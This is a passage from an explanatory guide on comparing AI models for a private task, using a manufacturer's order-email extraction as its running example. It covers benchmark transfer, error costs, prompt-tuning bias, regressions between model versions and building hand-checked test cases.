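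The gap varied between models, so it matters to someone choosing between two of them in a way that a uniform 24-point gap would not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues, and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60. Yet the share of patches that also satisfied the maintainers hardly rose, because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Those patches were closer to being usable, so a team willing to tidy them up would have gained something from the upgrade. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, one more than Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but the benchmark understated the gain because the improvement was mostly in code quality.

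It is less clear that benchmark scores generally rise faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. METR estimates a difference of 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. For only the models that were the best available at release, the estimate falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

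Public benchmarks can add some of what is missing. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects on FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether code is good enough to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that each maintainer spent more than 40 hours on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the marking combines hidden tests with a maintainer's own criteria, including style and the project's conventions. This makes the benchmark more informative for anyone who maintains a similar project, although a company's private code may follow quite different conventions.

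### Which model is best at labelling words

The manufacturer's job is closer to linguistic annotation, in which a model reads a short text and returns a label or a corrected form. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on nine such tasks in modern and historical English. The Gemini family did best overall, with large open models such as Kimi and GLM not far behind. Neither the GPT nor the Claude family was at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cost so much to run that the researchers gave them only one of the tests, classifying 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation. Fable narrowly beat Astra, but the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both.

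That last result shows that the more expensive models' large advantage elsewhere brought no visible benefit here. It doesn't prove that Gemini 3.5 Flash is the best of the three at this task, because the top scores were around 95%, and with 115 examples the margin of error on such a score is about 4 points either way. The overall ranking of families is also uncertain, because the researchers ran only 198 of the 432 possible combinations of model and task and estimated many of the missing results.

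How far a model trailed the best one depended heavily on the task. Qwen3.8 27B, a small open model, was only 2.5 points behind the leader at tagging parts of speech in 18th-century letters. But it scored 61% at deciding whether an ambiguous Old English noun was singular or plural, while the best model scored about 98%. On a third task, distinguishing Middle English nouns with confusing spellings, every model but one scored above 95%, so an upgrade could hardly have helped.

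Output format caused the worst failure. Most models scored above 97% at modernising the spelling of early printed texts, but gpt-oss-120b scored 32%. It had filled the answer field with labels such as "no_change" instead of the words, and sometimes the right word appeared only in its explanation. Even the best model on this task, GLM-5.2, changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter" despite an instruction to leave names alone.

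Changing something outside the model could also matter as much as changing the model. Tichý and colleagues had models find the dictionary form of Old English words, then added a program that checked each answer against a dictionary and, if necessary, sent the model a list of close matches to choose from. Accuracy rose in all 13 runs, by a median of 6.5 points.

### The case for trusting general scores

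There is still a strong argument that a model with much better public scores will probably be better at an untested task too, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

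This agreement is what allows the Epoch Capabilities Index to merge 59 benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is the steepness of each benchmark's curve. The method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. The curve also shows why progress is hard to see when scores are near the maximum. With s = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and 5 more points of capability raise its score to 62%. A model 40 points above the difficulty already scores 98.2%, and 5 more points raise its score only to 98.9%.

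The manufacturer's 200 emails could be seen as one more benchmark, though nobody has measured how difficult it is or how steeply scores on it rise with model capability. If it behaves like the other 59, a more capable model should score higher on it unless the current model already scores near the maximum.

A different statistical method gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. This combination explains about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. If skills traded off against one another, some weights would be negative.

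History also suggests that flawed tests can identify important advances. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. In 2012, for instance, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification test. That result set off the deep learning boom, whose benefits went far beyond classifying images.

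### Large gaps and small gaps

The two sets of evidence are compatible if general ability matters a lot when comparing models that are far apart and much less when comparing close ones. Part of the high correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing models released years apart. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the later model higher. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering only a short period might rank some models differently.

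Suppose a model's strength at any one task differs from its general ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each model. The difference between two models' random amounts then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A candidate that is 20 points ahead in general ability will be better at a given task more than 99% of the time, but one that is 3 points ahead will be better only about 66% of the time, so switching to it would be a mistake for about one task in three.

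Some task-specific differences follow a pattern. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker combination of scores, on which Claude models rank highest. For their general ability, Claude models tend to be better at tasks in which the model acts over many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This may help explain Valentine's one large gain. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about a month apart, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at the top of this second ranking and later versions of GPT-4o are near the bottom. A model released soon after another can therefore improve results on a narrow task by much more than its general scores suggest, or by less.

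This second pattern is only borderline statistically significant, and other studies have found one or three underlying abilities instead of two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too little. A 5-point gap on the index also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

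There is good evidence, from hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks, that large general gains tend to reach many tasks, and the progress in security since Valentine wrote fits that pattern. The claim that small gains do not reliably do so has weaker support. It rests on a plausible statistical argument, METR's comparison of a few models, the annotation results and accounts like Valentine's. None of these studies directly tests how well the gap in general ability between two models predicts their results on a private task, which would require comparing many pairs of models on many such tasks.

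It is also unclear how far the correlations between public benchmarks extend to private work. Epoch AI says they could arise because a single underlying ability improves performance at everything, or because developers work on many separate skills at once to meet customer demand. Under the first explanation, general progress would make models better at reading supplier emails, but under the second they would improve only if developers had trained them for something similar. Epoch sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

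## Deciding what counts as an improvement

If the manufacturer tests both models on its own emails, it doesn't have to guess how well public scores carry over. But it first has to define "better", because a different definition can reverse the result. Anthropic contrasts the vague goal that a model should "classify sentiments well" with an exact goal for a set of 10,000 Twitter posts, which sets minimum figures for quality and speed and allows at most a tenth of the errors to be egregious. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also puts choosing such figures before the first test.

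A model that already works for the task can serve as the standard for judging a new one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, did this when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month.

The manufacturer's definition should cover which emails count, what a correct record contains, how serious each kind of error is, and how large a gain would justify switching. The test includes emails that confirm or change an order, even replies in long threads, but not invoices or advertisements. "Delivery date" means the day the goods arrive. If an email gives no price, the price field should be blank.

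### Whole records or single fields

Suppose the current model fails 70 runs, with one field wrong in each. The candidate fails only 50, but usually because it reads the wrong order in a thread, which makes three fields wrong.

| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with all five fields right | 930 of 1,000 (93.0%) | 950 of 1,000 (95.0%) |
| Wrong fields | 70 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 |
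| Share of fields right | 98.6% | 97.0% |

The candidate scores 2 points higher on whole records and 1.6 points lower on fields. The manufacturer's software books each record as it stands, and one wrong field can be enough to delay production, so the company should count whole records. If a clerk checked every record and retyped the wrong fields, the share of correct fields would be a better guide to how much work remains.

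Measures disagree in real tests too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares how successive versions of several models grade a passage's relevance to a search query, from 0 to 3. On one set of queries, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same grade as a human assessor 59.8% of the time, up from 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The newer model was better for a task that needs exact grades, but possibly worse for one that only needs more relevant passages to get higher grades.

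### What each error costs

Both measures above treat all mistakes alike. In practice, the harness can let a model flag an unclear email for a person instead of filling in the record. Such a refusal costs a few minutes of staff time, whereas a wrong quantity that nobody notices can stop production. Suppose a refusal costs €2 and an unnoticed wrong record costs €40 on average, and that the failed runs now include refusals:

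| Outcome | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 930 runs, €0 | 950 runs, €0 |
| Refused | 60 runs, €120 | 10 runs, €20 |
| Wrong | 10 runs, €400 | 40 runs, €1,600 |
| Total | €520 | €1,620 |

The candidate has the higher pass rate, but its failures cost three times as much. The company can tell that they cost more without a precise estimate of the costs. The candidate makes 30 more wrong records and 50 fewer refusals, so it is cheaper only if a wrong record costs less than about 1.7 times (50/30) as much as a refusal.

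The same costs determine when a model should refuse. If it has probability p of being right, filling in the record costs €40 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the €2 cost of refusing only when p is above 95%.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) derives a similar rule and tests 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions call for a refusal, for example because they contain a false premise. Wrong answers lose more points when the mistake would do more harm, and unnecessary refusals lose a fixed amount. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Their overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.730 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.735 for GPT-5. That gap is too small to be a reason to prefer GPT-5, but it means that 14 points of extra accuracy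 brought no overall gain. Most jobs contain far fewer unanswerable questions, so a reluctance to refuse would usually do less damage.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. This is often helpful in a chat, but the manufacturer's software would receive a question where it needs a record.

### The prompt problem

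The company has probably spent months adjusting its prompt, adding a line whenever the current model got something wrong. Some of those lines correct mistakes that the candidate doesn't make, so using the same prompt for both tends to favour the current model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found some evidence of this when it tested each of 11 models with prompts optimised for the others. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with each model's ordinary prompt.

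The effect varies a lot, though. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. Verint's old prompt also worked well with most of the new models. Three ways of adapting it to one of them, Nova 2 Lite, brought no clear improvement.

Retuning the prompt for the candidate alone has the opposite bias, because the current model might have gained from the same work. There are three reasonable designs, and each answers a different question:

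| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same prompt for both | What happens if the company changes only the model? |
| Equal tuning effort for each | Which model does this job better after the same amount of work? |
| Best system for each | Which complete system should the company run? |

When a company tests a new model with its existing prompt, the result depends on that prompt. Yu and colleagues tested the upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with two prompts. With a simple prompt, exact agreement with the human grades on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a prompt that used a list of questions about each passage, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A company using the second prompt would switch to the new model, but one free to choose either prompt would keep the old model with the simple prompt, because that combination scored highest. A prompt written for GPT-5 Mini might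 change that choice.

Equal tuning effort can mean a day of one person's time per model, or the same number of trial prompts for each. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) applied the same five prompting methods to six models. Taking each model's best result changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the standard prompt, but with each model's best prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3%. Most of the average gain came from asking models to reason step by step, which o3 Mini already did. The manufacturer should tune on emails outside the 200 test cases, because tuning on the test cases may fit the prompt to those particular emails.

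The best-system design also allows different tools and settings. It is the right comparison if the company would run those two systems, but the result partly reflects how much work has gone into each, and that work can matter as much as the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and Zhang, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people used image generators to copy a picture. It attributes 51% of the gain from a newer model to the model itself and 49% to people changing their prompts.

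The company should start by testing both models with the same prompt, because that takes little work. If the candidate clearly wins with a prompt written for the current model, the company may not need to tune anything. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends starting this way, then making the smallest prompt change that fixes a measured failure. This makes it easy to see what caused each change in the results, but it tunes the prompt only for the candidate. The company should put the same amount of work into tuning the current model's prompt before crediting the whole gain to the new model.

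### Cases that the new model breaks

A candidate can score higher overall and still fail emails that the current model handled. Suppose it always passes eight emails that the current model always failed, and always fails four that the current model always passed. With five runs per email, it gains 40 passes and loses 20, so the total rises from 930 to 950. If the four emails it now fails come from the company's largest supplier, they may matter more than the eight it now passes. Staff also know the current model's usual mistakes and can watch for them, but they won't know where to look for the new ones.

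Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use "negative flip" for a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new one gets wrong. If the manufacturer's current model always passes 180 of the 200 emails and the new model fails 4 of those 180, the negative flip rate is 4/180, or 2.2%.

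Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but each new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 short programming tasks that the older model had solved. In one arithmetic problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the weekly income from 33 classes, but Qwen3 used 13, apparently counting only one weekday.

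Yu and colleagues found the same thing in commercial models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1, yet 5.7% of all judgements went from right to wrong, about a tenth of those the older version had got right. With the simple prompt, the figure for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was 28.0%, nearly half of the older model's correct judgements. (The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the correct judgements, but its accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgements.) Smaller updates made fewer correct judgements wrong, and the figure from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was 2.3%. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. The overall Gemini scores barely moved when the researchers repeated the test, but individual judgements could still have changed.

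One possible remedy is to keep both models and send the riskiest emails to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases, and it brought a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of their three main examples. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but made errors on other cases that the new model would have got right. No single warning sign reliably identified the flips across tasks and updates, so the manufacturer has to test for them.

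### Price, speed and reasoning effort

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts errors, refusals, price and speed into one formula. The cost of handling one email is

cost = C + λ_L·L + λ_E·E + λ_A·A

Here C is the provider's charge and L is the waiting time in seconds. E is 1 if the record is wrong, A is 1 if the model refuses, and each is otherwise 0. Each λ is the amount the company would pay to save a second or to avoid a wrong record or a refusal. For the manufacturer, λ_E is €40, λ_A is €2 and λ_L is close to zero, because nobody waits for the record. Speed matters more at Verint, whose system helps staff during customer calls. Verint rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate than the old model, because a typical response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds instead of about 1.1.

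Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an email and its prompt take 1,500 input tokens and the record takes 100 output tokens, one email costs 2 cents. A thousand tokens of reasoning would raise that to 7 cents. Even then, one unnoticed wrong record costs more than processing 500 emails, so the manufacturer shouldn't accept more errors to save on tokens.

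Token price alone can also be a misleading guide to cost. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher token price, because it wrote less. The company running the benchmark should record the actual charge for each run. It should also consider smaller models, since OpenAI suggests starting with the cheap Luna model for extraction jobs in the GPT-5.6 family, rather than the flagship Sol.

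*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the money spent per correct answer. At 2 cents a run and a 93% pass rate, a correct answer costs 2.2 cents. At 7 cents and 95%, it costs 7.4 cents. The measure works well when failures are obvious and the user can try again. The manufacturer would have to add the cost of having a person check the records, which the method allows.

Reasoning effort affects price, speed and errors, so each effort level is effectively a separate candidate. The level can also change by accident when you switch models, because GPT-5.4 commonly used no reasoning by default, while GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort. OpenAI advises keeping the old level for the first comparison and then trying one level lower.

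Higher reasoning effort does not always make a model better. When Lei and colleagues turned on reasoning in four models, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 points, but the models also answered more questions they should have refused. The overall score rose from 0.699 to about 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5, and hardly changed for the other two.

### Fixing the rule in advance

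The smallest gain that justifies switching models depends on what the switch costs. Suppose switching takes €3,000 of staff time, and the company handles 1,000 emails a month and wants the money back within a year. The candidate model then has to save €3,000/12,000, or €0.25, per email. If the whole saving came from fewer unnoticed errors, those errors would have to fall from 10 per 1,000 emails to fewer than 4.

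The company should write its rule down before it runs either model. Once the results are in, someone who is keen on the new model can usually find a measure on which it wins. If two models are equally good and a team looks at five unrelated measures, the candidate will lead on at least one of them about 97% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above half. A written rule might read:

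1. Each model gets one day of prompt tuning on emails outside the test set.
2. The candidate must cost at least €0.25 less per email, counting errors, refusals and the provider's charge.
3. It must pass at least four of five runs on each of ten emails that the company has marked as essential.
4. It must return 95% of records within a minute.
5. If it misses any of these conditions, the company keeps the current model.

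The rule also has to state how sure the company needs to be. Hughes (2026) argues in *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement* that a score is a noisy estimate. A measured saving of €0.26 therefore doesn't establish that the true saving is above €0.25, and the company needs a statistical test to determine how much doubt remains.

Verint had to replace its current model, so it needed a rule for choosing a new one. Its written rule was to eliminate any model with "a measurable decrease in correctness". In practice, Casey and colleagues also dropped Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B, whose estimated correctness was slightly higher than the old model's, because the data couldn't rule out a decrease. In effect, they required evidence of a gain, which is stricter than rejecting only models with evidence of a loss. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the largest estimated gain in correctness, but the company chose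 the cheaper Qwen3-32B as its main model, partly because it was available in every region.

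## Writing the first cases by hand

Once the manufacturer has written down its rule, it needs emails to test the models on, starting with the 40 seeds. A mistake in a seed does more damage than one in a generated case, because the team will derive four generated cases from each seed. One wrong delivery date can spoil five of the 200 cases, or 2.5% of the benchmark, which is more than the two-point gap between the two models in the example.

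### What a seed contains

The seed for the bolt order might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The supplier's email and any earlier messages in the thread, exactly as the company's software passes them to the model |
| Correct answer | Order 4471, item FB-08, quantity 120, unit price €0.42, delivery date 14 March 2026 |
| Reason for inclusion | The email mentions the old delivery date as well as the new one |
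| Source | Random sample of the past year's emails |
| Date | Email received 2 March 2026, seed written 7 December 2026 |

Some emails have no single correct record. If a supplier gives two delivery dates and nothing shows which one applies, the seed can hold a condition that a program can check, such as "the model flags this email for a person".

Without the date the email arrived, nobody can tell which day "next Tuesday" is. The reason for inclusion helps anyone who later wants to change or delete the seed. The source shows whether the email came from a random sample or from a collection of emails that a model got wrong, and the two need separate treatment.

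The people who process the orders should write the seed cases. They know that one supplier quotes prices per hundred bolts, and that another's "week 12" means the Friday of that week. A programmer could easily miss both and write a record that looks right but is wrong. Makers of recent coding benchmarks rely on specialists for the same reason. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 tasks, each with a reference solution hidden from the models.

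But experts may use knowledge that the model never receives. If neither the email nor the prompt mentions the per-hundred pricing, a model can get the unit price right only by luck. The company should add that fact to its prompt before it tests either model.

### Choosing the emails

Staff who pick emails from memory will tend to pick memorable ones, so it is better to start with a random sample. At 1,000 emails a month, taking every 60th email from the past year gives 200. Someone sorts these by kind, and the team divides most of the seeds in the same proportions:

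| Kind of email | Emails in the sample | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| States all five values plainly | 100 | 16 |
| Changes a value from earlier in the thread | 50 | 8 |
| Gives the date as a week number or in words | 25 | 4 |
| Leaves out at least one value | 25 | 4 |
| Rare but costly if misread | 0 | 8 |

The last row needs a different method. A supplier may switch from pricing per piece to pricing per hundred only once or twice a year, and a sample of 200 will probably miss it. Staff have to think of such emails themselves and search the archive for them. They should choose emails by how much a misreading would cost, whether or not the current model misread them.

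These eight seeds make up 20% of the set, but emails like them make up perhaps 0.5% of real emails, which distorts the overall pass rate. If a model passes 95% of its runs on ordinary emails and 55% on the rare ones, its pass rate on the 40 seeds is 87%. On real emails it would be about 94.8%. The company can report the two groups separately or weight each by its real frequency.

The choice of cases may also affect the gap between models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) drew tasks from more projects and more kinds of work than the earlier version of the company's coding benchmark, including security patches, to get closer to the real mix of coding work. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the earlier version to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, widening the gap between them from 7 points to 19. Cognition also made the tasks larger and the marking stricter, and the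 scores don't show how much each change contributed.

### Writing and checking the answers

The writer should fill in the correct record before seeing any model's output. Copying the record from the company's order system would be quicker, but the current model produced those records. If it entered a wrong date and nobody noticed, that date would become the "correct" answer. The current model would then pass by repeating its mistake, and a candidate that gave the right date would fail.

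*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, discusses a broader form of this risk, that models may have an advantage on a benchmark they helped build. The paper compares 15 models from the families that had filtered its questions with three models from other families. The 15 scored much higher, but the paper attributes this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. With only three models in the second group, the comparison can't rule out an unfair advantage.

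Next, a second person who knows the work answers every email independently, seeing only the email and the prompt, as the model will. This also reveals answers that depend on unwritten knowledge. Reviewing the first person's answers would take less time, but a reviewer can easily approve a plausible date without working it out.

Public benchmarks contain errors even after review. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three developers checked each of that benchmark's tasks, but an estimated 5–10% still contained errors. METR's review of already accepted patches showed that experts also disagree. A record with five fields leaves much less room for opinion than a software patch, so the manufacturer should see fewer disagreements.

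Suppose the two people disagree on six of the 40 emails:

- Two disagreements are slips, and the team corrects them.
- Three come from a gap in the rules, such as whether the unit price includes a discount for early payment. The company decides, adds the rule to its prompt, and rechecks the other seeds that mention discounts.
- On the last email, the two people still disagree after talking it over. The team drops it and takes another email of the same kind from the sample. If both agree that a careful clerk would ask the supplier, the team can instead keep the email and make flagging it the correct answer.

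The team should count the emails it drops. People disagree most about difficult emails, so dropping many of them makes the benchmark easier than the real job.

Testing the checker on each seed before running any model on it is also worthwhile. Pigott requires the reference solution to score 1 and the untouched code to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other sample solutions, including low-effort ones and ones designed to trick the marking program, and the program must classify these correctly. The manufacturer can give its checker the correct record, an empty record, and a record with one wrong field, and only the correct one should pass.

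### Saving what a model gets wrong

Many people collect cases in a less planned way. The programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, describes how he does it in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. When a model fails a task at the first attempt during his usual programming, he considers saving the task, but he adds it only if one of the best available models failed it. His collection builds on Carlini's benchmark of everyday requests.

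In one of his cases, Yang needed to convert a recording of a terminal session into a series of plain-text frames. An existing program made animated images from such recordings, so he gave a model the program's source code and asked for a version that produced text. The new version's logic for when to emit a frame differed slightly from the original's. While preparing the test, Yang found that the model succeeded if he explained this part of the program. He left the explanation out of the saved prompt because he thought a model shouldn't need it.

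Turning a failure into a test takes Yang little extra work, because he already has a real task and a wrong answer, and knows what is wrong with the answer. Looking for a prompt that makes a model pass also helps him find faults in the test. He doesn't mind if models eventually solve every task, because that means they have become better at what he needs.

Companies also build tests from their own work. In June 2026 Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, introduced Ramp SWE-Bench, a private coding benchmark based on its own engineering problems. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from other companies. Its tasks include calculating taxes and getting bills right.

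### Why a set of failures gives a biased comparison

Yang's collection is good for testing whether a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, but poor for judging which of two models is better, because it leaves out the tasks the old model got right. Yang says he usually asks one-shot questions that a model can answer, so most of what he asks would never enter his benchmark.

Suppose the manufacturer runs its current model once on 200 emails. The model has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 easy emails and a 30% chance of passing each of 100 hard ones, so its true pass rate is 60%. On average it fails 10 of the easy emails and 70 of the hard ones. The team saves these 80 failures as its benchmark.

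If the same model tries the 80 emails again, it should pass 9 of the 10 easy ones and 21 of the 70 hard ones, for a total of 30, or 37.5%. It passes some because its earlier failures were partly bad luck.

Now suppose a candidate also has a true pass rate of 60%, but which emails it fails is unrelated to which ones the current model fails. The emails the current model fails are then no harder than average for the candidate, so it passes 60% of them.

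| | All 200 emails | The 80 saved failures |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, original run | 60% | 0% |
| Current model, new run | 60% | 37.5% |
| Candidate identical to the current model | 60% | 37.5% |
| Equally good candidate with unrelated weaknesses | 60% | 60% |

A team that compares the identical candidate's 37.5% with the recorded zero will see a large gain where none exists. Running the current model again removes this error, but the comparison is still unfair to the current model, which trails an equally good candidate by 22.5 points. Even a worse candidate, with unrelated weaknesses and a true pass rate of 50%, would lead by 12.5 points on the saved emails, despite being 10 points worse on the full set.

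Real models share some weaknesses, so the bias will usually be smaller than in the last row, and its size probably depends on how closely the models are related. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this by filtering test sets against one model at a time to make them harder. Filtering could change how the other models ranked, and could unfairly disadvantage models built from the same base model as the filtering model. The models were older and much smaller than current ones, but the same reasoning applies. If the manufacturer tests only on its current model's failures, the next version of that model may be at a disadvantage against another developer's model.

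A set of failures also misses new mistakes on emails that the current model handles well. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this kind of selection can remove whole skills that the job requires from the test because one model has already mastered them. In the example, only 10 of the 100 easy emails remain. If a candidate model misread plain order confirmations, the saved emails would barely show it.

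The remedy is to choose the main set of cases without looking at any model's results. If that set is too easy to show differences between the models, the team can add more emails of a difficult kind, such as long threads. It should choose these by their content, not by whether the current model failed them.

The collected failures are still useful as a separate list. A company that has lost money because of a particular mistake will want to know whether the candidate still makes it. But the team should report this result separately and rerun the current model on the same list. If the candidate fixes 30 of the 80 known failures and the current model also fixes 30 when rerun, the result doesn't show that the candidate is better.

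Selecting tasks that are hard for several models spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because they were hard for the frontier models of the time. A later model that wasn't used in the selection could look somewhat better compared with those models than it really is.

### How many seeds are enough for a first look

Forty seeds are enough to reveal a major problem. If a candidate model writes dates in a format that the company's software rejects, it will fail nearly every email, and even ten seeds would show that. But forty are too few to detect a two-point difference, because each seed counts for 2.5 points.

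The number of seeds also limits how many kinds of email the test can cover. A random set of 40 emails has a 13% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up 5% of the company's mail. For a kind that makes up 2%, the chance is 45%, but it drops to about 2% in a random sample of 200. The team should therefore sort 200 emails before choosing its seeds, since sorting an email takes seconds, while writing and checking a full answer takes minutes.

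Running a few cases many times doesn't solve this problem. Specific Labs ran each of Real-SWE's ten tasks eight times with each of eight combinations of model and harness. Fable 5.1 came first, solving the task in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). The repeated runs give a fairly good idea of how often Fable solves these ten tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on ten others. A single unusual task can move the score by up to 10 points.

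*ExpertCrowd-SWE* ran each of its 100 tasks five times and found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5, at 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 63.7%. Both scored far higher than Claude Fable 5.1, at 46.5%. With only 40 seeds, the manufacturer will be able to distinguish even fewer models, so it should use the seeds to find faults in its prompt and checker, and to rule out candidates that are clearly worse.

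### Writing answers only where they matter

Sometimes emails are plentiful but correct answers are slow to write. The manufacturer could run both models on 1,000 old emails for a few tens of euros, but writing 1,000 correct records would take weeks. Most of those records wouldn't be needed to compare the two models, because when both return the same record, they are either both right or both wrong.

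Suppose the models return different records for 60 of the 1,000 emails. Staff write the correct answers for those 60 without seeing either model's record. The candidate is right on 35, the current model is right on 15, and neither is right on the other 10. The candidate is ahead by 20 emails out of 1,000, or two percentage points. Staff would have found the same gap if they had written answers for all 1,000.

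With many models, there are too many disagreements to label them all. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, developed a method called Select-LLM for deciding which to label next. It gives each model j a weight w_j, an estimate of the probability that this model is the best, and starts with equal weights. For each unlabelled case it then calculates

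agreement = Σ_j Σ_k w_j · w_k · s(j, k)

Here s(j, k) measures how similar the answers of models j and k are, with 1 meaning identical. A person labels the case with the lowest agreement. Select-LLM then multiplies each model's weight by e^(s/τ), where s is now the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant τ controls how much each label changes the weights.

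The weights direct effort towards the models that might still win. Suppose two leading models each have a weight of 0.45 and a third has 0.10, and that answers either match exactly (s = 1) or not at all (s = 0). If the leaders agree on one email and only the third model differs, the agreement is 0.82. If the leaders differ on another email and the third model matches one of them, the agreement is about 0.51. Select-LLM chooses the second email, where agreement is lower, because the answer will help to separate the leaders.

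Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets, using stored answers from 156 models. It identified the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The advantage is less certain with very few labels. On six datasets, a simpler method that picks the cases with the least agreement was ahead at first, sometimes until as much as 16% of the pool had been labeled. In a pool of 500 cases, 16% is 80 labels, twice the manufacturer's 40 seeds.

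The method assumes reliable labels and needs a fixed list of models. It is meant to find the best model on the given pool of cases, which may not be the best on next year's emails. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) addresses the online version of the problem, in which cases arrive over time.

The 60 labelled emails show which of the two models is better, but not how often either is right, because both may be wrong on many of the other 940. The labels are also hard to reuse, because a third model will disagree with the first two on emails that nobody has labelled. The manufacturer can reuse its 40 seeds for the next release because they don't depend on which models it compared.

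## Generating more cases and reviewing them

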